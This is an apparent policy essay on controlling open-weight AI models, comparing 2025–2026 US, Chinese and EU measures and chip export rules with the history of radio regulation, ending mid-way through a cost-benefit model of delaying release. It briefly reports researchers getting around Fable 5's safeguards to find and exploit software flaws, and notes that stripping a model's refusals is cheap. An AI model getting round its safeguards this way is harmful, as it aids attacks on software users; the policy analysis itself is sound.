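The companies that host models are easier to identify than the models they run. Iveta Yuskeselieva argues in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (2026) that delivery through cloud intermediaries hides the license terms that apply to open models. A regulator might have similar trouble finding out which model a service uses, unless it could require the host to disclose it.

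A person refused by one host may also find another abroad, or rent chips directly and install the model without telling the owner what the chips are for. The rental leaves a payment record, but that record doesn't distinguish running the model from other uses, such as weather forecasting. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

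Rules for hosts and chip owners would be most useful against harms that need many users or a lot of computing power, such as thousands of simultaneous hacking attempts with a model the size of Kimi K3. They would do little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer from a model small enough to run on a gaming computer.

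## What controls on model weights have governments tried?

Governments have mostly controlled weights that companies keep private, or the chips used to train models. The United States, the European Union and China have also written rules on published weights, but all three let developers publish most models.

### The US Diffusion rule of 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also contained the first American export controls on model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a company needed a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the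 Commerce Department used the total as a rough measure of a model's capability.

A common estimate of the total is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule would have affected only future models.

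Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could receive controlled weights without a license if they stored them in secure facilities outside China and other embargoed countries. The department would normally refuse a license to companies from anywhere else. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export controls.

The rule exempted open-weight models. American export law generally doesn't cover published software and technology. The department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. A company could therefore have needed a license to send its weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

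The exemption for open models also limited the controls on closed ones. A closed model needed no license if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model. In principle, a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a model that took more than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to match. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the announcement, but it had trained R1's base model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

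A company that trained an open model further and kept the result private needed a license if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model had been trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the new total, without a license.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Commerce Department calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation." Seven Republican senators had argued in April that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese substitutes. These complaints were mostly about American sales abroad rather than the publication of weights.

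Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department rescinded it, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, no company had to get a license for its weights under the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

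### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government certain advanced models before releasing them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review could take up to 30 days and focused on hacking and other threats to national security. The order explicitly did not require a license. Review was voluntary even for developers planning to publish weights, and Chinese developers had little reason to take part.

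Ten days later the government imposed a mandatory control. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially its restricted model, Mythos 5, with safeguards for public use. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Users who got past them could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign person. The letter treated use of a model over the internet as a transfer. The license requirement covered both a customer in Toronto and foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices.

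According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. It later changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 a second letter allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

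HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the pre-release review can be when the government may impose export controls on a company at the last minute. Taking part did not guarantee that a company would avoid those controls, since Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The main legal question is whether letting a foreigner use a model amounts to exporting it. Harvard Law Review doubts that it does, because the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export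 controls. The firm also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that the department does not already have that power.

The government's best reply may be that access to Fable 5 gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can use distillation, which means training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers. But the regulations treat a similar case leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code is not an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

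The directive's other weakness was its breadth. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but it covered every foreigner, whatever their purpose. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never decide whether the controls were legal.

The directive worked quickly because Anthropic controlled every copy of Fable 5. Officials had to deal with only one company, as the Navy did with General Electric in 1919. The same directive would have had little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

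The government's legal case is strongest just before publication, when the weights are still a private file, and much weaker afterward. Handing over weights is much more clearly a transfer of technology than answering questions is, but the export regulations exclude software that is already widely available. About two months after the department lifted the controls, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to the hacking ability of the model Anthropic had restricted in April.

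### Chinese models in the United States

US officials considered limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, the month Kimi K3 came out. They do not appear to have since imposed a general ban on downloading or hosting the weights.

Such a ban would need a different legal basis from the June directive, because export law covers what leaves the country. One candidate is Executive Order 13873, from 2019, which lets the Commerce Department block dealings in information technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review notes that the order was designed for imports, so it fit Fable 5 poorly but would fit Kimi K3 better.

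In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and to stop the company from sending updates to existing American users. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates. A ban on a model would have less effect on people who had already downloaded the weights, because the model would keep working.

The emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order also exempts "informational materials" from the president's restrictions. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A court would have to decide whether model weights are informational material, which is about as unsettled as whether they are speech.

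Governments have found it easier to control their own equipment. In early 2025 Texas, New York, Virginia and other states banned DeepSeek from government devices. A state can enforce such a ban because it owns the devices, but the ban does not affect what residents do on their own devices.

### China's draft catalogue

China has more direct power over most of the leading open developers. Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights. He concluded that officials must have considered the risks of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

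Webster thought officials tolerated open models partly because the models had put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped startups attract investment and talent, and challenged the high prices of American companies. He doubted officials were very worried about dissidents using the models, because anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users. He thought hacking was more likely to change the government's mind.

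Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed additions to the national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of another 26. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws.

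Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports how the ministry would treat the ways a company might take a restricted model abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or their own software | Not an export of the model |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model |
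| Installs the model on servers abroad | Export, which needs a license |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic license |
| Releases the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic license |
| Exports technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |

An automatic license works much like a notification. The ministry said that companies could export essentially as soon as they had filed.

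The American directive, Lutnick's letter, treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as a transfer of technology. China's draft takes nearly the opposite approach. It does not restrict hosted use but covers the transfer of the model itself, which the Chinese government cannot reverse.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, because nobody can recall it, and requires a license at first publication. When the license is automatic, it resembles the one in the American Radio Act of 1912, which officials could not refuse. The Chinese ministries could change this far more easily than Hoover could, because they write the catalogue themselves. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

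It is unclear how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to general-purpose models, because repairing software and attacking it take many of the same skills. Read narrowly, the ban may cover only specialized attack tools, but officials who read it broadly could use it to stop the release of a model like GLM-5.3, because an automatic license does not apply to technology that companies may not export at all.

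The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026) put one part of the plan into effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including in deals already under way. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements fit open release badly because a public download has no single recipient or destination and usually no price.

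Companies have registered anyway. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, cites an account affiliated with state television, which said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the new requirement did not keep China's best open model off the internet. Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

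### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It covers models offered in the EU, including those with published weights, wherever the developer is based. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most developers of these models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

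Open developers are exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A license that forbids commercial use does not meet this condition, so the original LLaMA would not have qualified even if Meta had let everyone download it.

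Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion rule's threshold. They must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, but the other duties still apply.

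Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times over the EU threshold. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, the estimate counts only those weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, so it would have reached the EU threshold after about

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens

Reaching the American threshold would have taken 160 trillion. A model built like Kimi K3 could therefore easily count as a systemic risk in Europe but have been far too small for the Diffusion rule to cover, even if its developer had kept it closed.

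The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model. The European Commission acts mainly afterward, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have already been published, the developer could do little more than take down the main copy.

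The Act also does little to control people who alter open models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Prosecutors could still charge someone who used the altered model to commit a crime, but under other laws.

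### Chip controls

American chip controls do not mention published weights, but they affect who can train a model worth publishing. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times. The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

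Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

Training needs a great many of these chips. In practice they might average 40 percent of their top speed, so 10,000 H100s would take

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹²) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days, to train a model at the EU's threshold. By contrast, 18 H100s are enough to hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3. Chip controls can therefore delay the next model much more effectively than they can stop people from running the last one.

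AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but adds that Chinese companies have found ways to narrow the gap. One was to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which the older controls did not stop because the chips never entered the country.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), a US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the license requirement applies to the chips, the government does not have to argue that remote use is itself an export, as it did with Fable 5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major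 releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses remote access to such chips. Moonshot has reason to stress the damage, and the rule is too new to check the forecast.

Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. Webster points out that companies with few chips struggle to serve customers while training the next model. If they publish the weights, hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips, and the developer still gets the attention. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because the companies had other reasons to publish. But if it is large, tighter chip controls could lead Chinese developers to train fewer models and publish a larger share of them.

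The controls also depend on trade policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

### Training, publication, hosting and use

The table sorts the measures by the point at which they act. The Diffusion rule's controls on weights applied when a company sent a private file to someone abroad, which does not exactly match any point in the table. Publication is the closest, although publishing the file would have removed the need for a license.

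| Point of control | Measures | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | US chip controls, including the rule on remote access | May delay new models, but existing ones stay available |
| Publication | Diffusion rule | Exempt |
| Publication | US voluntary review | None unless the developer takes part |
| Publication | China's draft catalogue | Automatic license for a new release; technology already public is outside the catalogue |
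| Publication | EU AI Act | Duties for developers, but no need for permission |
| Hosting | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None, since it named only two closed models |
| Use | State bans on DeepSeek | Apply only to government devices |

The strictest measures apply to training and hosting, where a government can deal with a few large companies. The Fable 5 directive is the clearest case of a control that immediately changed what people could do, but it lasted less than three weeks. The chip controls have lasted much longer, and Chinese developers have kept publishing models despite them.

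An open developer permanently gives up control of a model's weights by publishing them, and no government in the table routinely refuses permission to do so. China's draft comes closest, because it would make developers file for a license first. American developers can publish without asking anyone, as can developers in the EU that meet their duties there. After publication, these measures mostly don't reach people who run copies on their own computers.

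## Which radio controls could work on open weights?

Most lasting radio controls targeted people or companies that needed something a government could withhold, such as a clear frequency, an advertiser or a partner station abroad. AI developers and hosting companies still need things a government can withhold, but someone who has already downloaded a model needs very few.

### Licensing developers

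The Federal Radio Commission could refuse any American station a frequency, and a station without one could not reach its audience. Leading AI developers are about as easy to find as broadcasters were, so a government could require them to get a license before publishing weights. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines this kind of rule, which it calls "approval regulation," and the lawsuits that might follow under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

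Revoking a developer's license after it published a model would do little, because people could keep using the model. But a regulator could refuse to let the developer publish the next one. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that countries building on Chinese models depend less on the weights they already have than on the next release. If so, a refusal would seriously harm a developer, as refusing to renew a license harmed a radio station.

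The main weakness of licensing is that one publisher abroad is enough to defeat it. John Brinkley's border station added a single program to the American airwaves and left most of the others under control, whereas a single unlicensed developer can supply the whole world. A national rule therefore sets back the best available open model only as far as the best developer it doesn't cover:

setback = lag of the best developer outside the rule − lag of the best developer overall

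The lag is how many days a developer's open model is behind the closed ones. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. If the United States had barred its developers from publishing, it would not have set open models back, because Moonshot's model would still have been available. If China had barred its developers, and nobody else had anything better than Ergo, the setback would have been 175 − 93 = 82 days. A Chinese ban might have a larger effect after a few years, since developers elsewhere would no longer have new Chinese models to learn from.

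Restrictions in one country also let competitors elsewhere advertise that their models don't carry the same risk. After the American directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," according to Lawfare. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the directive was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But Cody also reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so the availability of alternatives may not fully explain why the controls ended.

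### Allocation by service

The Washington conference of 1927 gave ships, broadcasters and other services separate bands so they would not interfere with each other. Copies of a model don't interfere with each other, so there is nothing similar to divide. The nearest equivalent would be to reserve dangerous abilities for particular users, as Anthropic does when it offers Mythos to selected organizations and Fable to everyone else.

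This is difficult with open weights, because everyone gets the same file. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies." If a developer could confine dangerous biological knowledge to a separable part of a model, it could publish the rest and offer that part only to vetted laboratories.

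Even then, the division would be harder to maintain than the one between ships and broadcasters. A ship that strayed into the broadcasting band lost contact with the coast stations it needed, whereas someone who trained the missing biology back into a model would lose nothing.

### Control of chips

The US Navy could keep the alternator from the British because only one company made it. The control mattered only until vacuum tubes outperformed it. Advanced AI chips are also physical goods from a few suppliers. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by using serial numbers to track inventories.

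Chips are still hard to track after the first sale. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market that is growing faster than the regulatory system meant to contain it. The American rule of November 2026 was partly a response to this diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, it added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many buyers headquartered in the United States.

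How long a lead in chips lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that a developer has 1/k of the leader's computing power, and that better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by g every year. The developer then reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln(k) / ln(g) years

If k is 10 and g is 3, for example, t is about 2.1 years. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. With the same g, that gap would mean American developers have only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The real ratio is probably higher, so something else must be narrowing the gap.

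Amodei's explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He writes that it takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Rented and smuggled chips would help too. If he is right, chip controls lose much of their effect unless closed developers can also stop competitors from collecting their models' answers. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells its models' answers, so it has a commercial reason to reach the same conclusion.

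Chinese companies are also working on substitutes for American chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day of its release in spring 2026. Running a model is easier than training one, so this does not show that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's.

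Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. An article in Just Security similarly argues that they may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A delay could still be useful if software makers used it to repair flaws before open models could find them.

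### Control of people with copies

Britain could license radio listeners because the fee was small and the BBC did not need everyone to pay. A ban on possessing dangerous weights would need much better compliance. The investment firm a16z reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026. Nobody knows how many people have copies. Suppose only a million do, and 99.9 percent of them obey an order to delete the file. A thousand people would still have copies and could make more.

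Most people who obeyed a ban on using open-weight models would pose little danger. Amodei gives this as a reason not to bar American businesses from using them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

Governments have more success controlling which models run on their own computers. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. One example is a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

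Removing physical equipment is much more expensive than deleting a model, which costs almost nothing. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, out of rural American phone and internet networks. It later had to add another $3 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years on. But an inspector can see whether a mast still carries a Huawei antenna, whereas outsiders can hardly tell whether anyone kept a copy of a deleted model.

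### Blocking downloads

Soviet jammers achieved something whenever they spoiled a program, even if listeners heard the next one. A block on downloads has to succeed every time, because a person needs only one copy. If blocking stopped 95 percent of attempts, a radio listener would miss 19 programs out of 20. Someone who made 50 attempts to download a model, each with the same independent chance of success, would get it with a probability of

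1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

In practice, whatever stops one attempt to get the file may also stop the rest, so the attempts are not independent. But anyone who succeeds can pass the file on. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, small enough to carry across a border in a pocket.

While American officials were preparing their first export controls on AI models, CEPA, a Washington think tank, questioned in an article how any government could restrict the movement of open-source software. It pointed out that existing controls had not kept Western chips out of Russian missiles.

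China has reportedly blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there can still get its models through mirror sites. The government seems to tolerate the mirrors, so this is a weak test of what a determined censor could do. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States, so an American block might not survive in court. Blocking would probably discourage casual users, as jamming did.

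### Pressure on hosts and repositories

Britain closed most offshore radio stations in 1967 by threatening to prosecute the advertisers and suppliers they depended on. The closest equivalents for open models are hosting companies and repositories such as Hugging Face. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

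Other measures would put pressure on the developers' business. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List in 2025. American companies would then have needed a license to use their models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions.

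Moonshot relies on hosts being easy to find. Its license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, and a government could pressure the same businesses. This would affect most users of Kimi K3, but not people who run smaller models at home or rent from a host abroad.

Losing American business would hurt the developers less than losing advertisers hurt the offshore stations. Moonshot's revenue from its hosted service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, but the company also has customers outside the United States. Sharma argues that open models help create demand for Chinese chips and data centers, which the Chinese government supports. If so, the government might replace some of the lost income.

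The BBC made the 1967 ban easier to accept by opening its own pop station. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Sharma proposes offering other countries American open models along with computing power and financing. Good alternatives might win over ordinary users of Chinese models, but a criminal would have little reason to switch to a safer model.

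### Treaties

States joined radio agreements because a station that ignored the rules could spoil reception for its own country's ships and listeners as well as for foreigners. Other countries would soon notice a breach of a treaty on publishing weights, because publication is public. But a country that let its companies publish a dangerous model would not necessarily suffer more than its rivals, and it might gain influence.

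China's leaders want both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but Webster points out that he also called for stronger awareness of risk and for ensuring "security and controllability." Amodei thinks limited cooperation to prevent biological weapons made with AI may be possible, because it is in China's interest too. A pandemic, like radio interference, can harm the country where it started. But an attacker can aim a hacking tool at one country, so an agreement on biology looks more promising than a general one.

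China would probably want something in return for restricting open release, as Mexico did before it closed Brinkley's station. Advanced chips are an obvious offer, but Amodei, who wants global safety testing, also wants to keep those chips from China. A treaty would also need more members as training became cheaper and more countries could produce capable models.

### The conditions compared

| Radio control | Condition that decided the outcome | Does it hold for weights? |
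|---|---|---|
| Station licenses | Stations needed the government's permission to keep broadcasting | Partly: developers want to publish again, but one abroad is enough |
| Allocation by service | Users of the same band spoiled each other's signals | No |
| Control of the alternator | There was one maker, and at first no good substitute | For now, with the most advanced chips |
| Licenses for listeners | The government could tolerate evasion | Not for dangerous models |
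| Jamming | Listeners needed clear reception for every program | No: one download is enough |
| The 1967 Act | Stations needed suppliers and advertisers on land | For hosted models, but not for private copies |
| Frequency treaties | Each state suffered when the rules failed | Perhaps for biology, less clearly for hacking |

### Proposals since Kimi K3

The current debate began with Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 and reports that American officials might restrict Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

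The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and repair an open model's weaknesses. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms."

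They warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, which is consistent with the weakness of national licensing. They also prefer to wait until harm is demonstrated, but this fits badly with their acceptance that a government cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published.

The politics today are different from those of 1927. Makers of radio sets wanted regulation then, but their closest counterparts today are makers of chips and computers, and Nvidia, AMD and Dell all signed the letter. Free models presumably help them sell hardware.

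Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model could quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while a defense would take years to deploy.

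Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer could not publish it, the tests would amount to a license and would have the same weakness abroad. He partly acknowledges this when he writes that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. American policy has lately moved away from what he wants. The government's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

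Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a worry, shared by Trump administration adviser David Sacks, that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Wheeler made a similar complaint about radio licenses. This complaint is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the tests, but a weaker reason to have no tests.

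Khawam proposes applying export controls at the right chokepoints. The history of radio suggests that the best candidates are chips, hosting companies and weights that a developer has not yet published. Chatham House expects people to get around any single control and recommends using several layers, which could include limits on the computing power available for training and on access to running models.

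Leading American AI companies want an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill with a similar aim. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that, in return, any company using the safe harbor should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

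This proposal is closer to the bargain in radio licensing than the others, because broadcasters accepted the commission's rules in exchange for a protected frequency. It would work only if the companies valued the safe harbor more than the sales they would lose to their own free models. If Congress granted the protection without conditions, they would have no reason to accept the bargain. The plan would also increase the number of capable open models, so the risk evaluations would matter a great deal.

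Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, would spread the duties more widely. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he proposes making developers responsible for testing and release, and repositories for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact. Companies that build products would be responsible for what their AI systems can do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He draws on road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass tests and bars can lose their licenses.

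Buytaert's approach suits a company that lets an AI system edit its website, because the company decides whether the system may delete a page. A criminal who downloads a model, connects it to hacking tools and uses it controls every step after release. For dangers that later safeguards could not prevent in time, Buytaert would let a government block publication, but only with clear evidence on two points:

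1. Releasing the model would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools.
2. Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country or distribution channel.

As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model was dangerous enough to meet the first condition. The second condition is hard for one country to meet unless the model is well ahead of everything developers elsewhere have published or will soon publish.

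### Interference and misuse

The most serious objection to using radio as a precedent is that radio licensing dealt mainly with interference, while the case for controlling weights rests mostly on misuse. Two honest broadcasters on the same frequency harm each other without meaning to, and both may gain if a regulator separates them, whereas a criminal gains nothing from a rule that makes crime harder. Interference also occurs whatever a station is broadcasting, so an inspector does not have to judge anyone's intentions. If the 1927 Act succeeded because of these differences, a regulator of AI models can learn very little from its success.

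Governments also used radio controls for purposes that had little to do with interference. The US Navy wanted to keep the alternator out of British hands. Wartime governments closed amateur stations and hunted for spies, and Nazi Germany punished people for what they listened to. American regulators took Brinkley's Kansas station off the air after he used it to prescribe medicines. Whether these controls worked depended largely on whether the authorities could find the activity or cut off something it needed. We can check whether those conditions hold for model weights, even though copies of weights don't interfere with each other as radio signals do.

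Even with this reply, the comparison holds only in part, because controls on misuse worked less well than the 1927 Act. Amateur stations were closed only temporarily, Brinkley began broadcasting from Mexico, and many Germans kept listening to foreign stations. Still, the history of radio shows that companies with something to lose will often obey a regulator that can find them.

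## How should a release be decided when its reach is unknown?

Governments and developers have the most control over a model's weights before publication, when they know least about what people will do with them. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and other scholars call it Collingridge's dilemma.

### Collingridge's dilemma

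Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow," according to a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). One reason is that people build businesses and habits around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that these people then have an interest in keeping the technology and obstruct effective control.

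Radio fits the dilemma fairly well. In 1912 Congress could have given officials strong powers over broadcasting when there were no broadcasters to object, but it had no reason to. By 1928 everyone could hear the interference, and the Federal Radio Commission had to deal with about 700 stations, their lawyers and their listeners. Control was difficult and slow but still possible, because a station's interference stopped the day it closed.

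Once model weights have been openly released, it may be impossible to control them later, because private copies remain. This would be true even if every company that had built a product on the model wanted it gone, so vested interests are only part of the problem.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. He preferred decisions that keep several options open and have a low "control cost," his term for the cost of correcting a mistake. This is a reason to offer a model through a hosted service first, because a developer cannot correct copies of the weights that others have already downloaded. But Collingridge also distrusted dependence on a few large, inflexible systems such as nuclear power stations. That is a reason to release weights openly, because doing so makes users less dependent on a few large AI companies.

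### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either publish the weights now or spend T months testing it first. Each month of delay costs b, the benefit that users would otherwise have had. Publishing has a probability p of causing serious harm, H. If the model is dangerous, the wait has a probability q of revealing it. The developer would then keep the weights private, which would prevent the harm but also give up the model's later benefit, V. There is also a probability r that a rival will publish an equal model anyway, so that holding back prevents nothing. Waiting is worthwhile if

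p × q × (1 − r) × (H − V) > b × T

The table uses invented numbers, with T at 6 months and q at 0.5 throughout.

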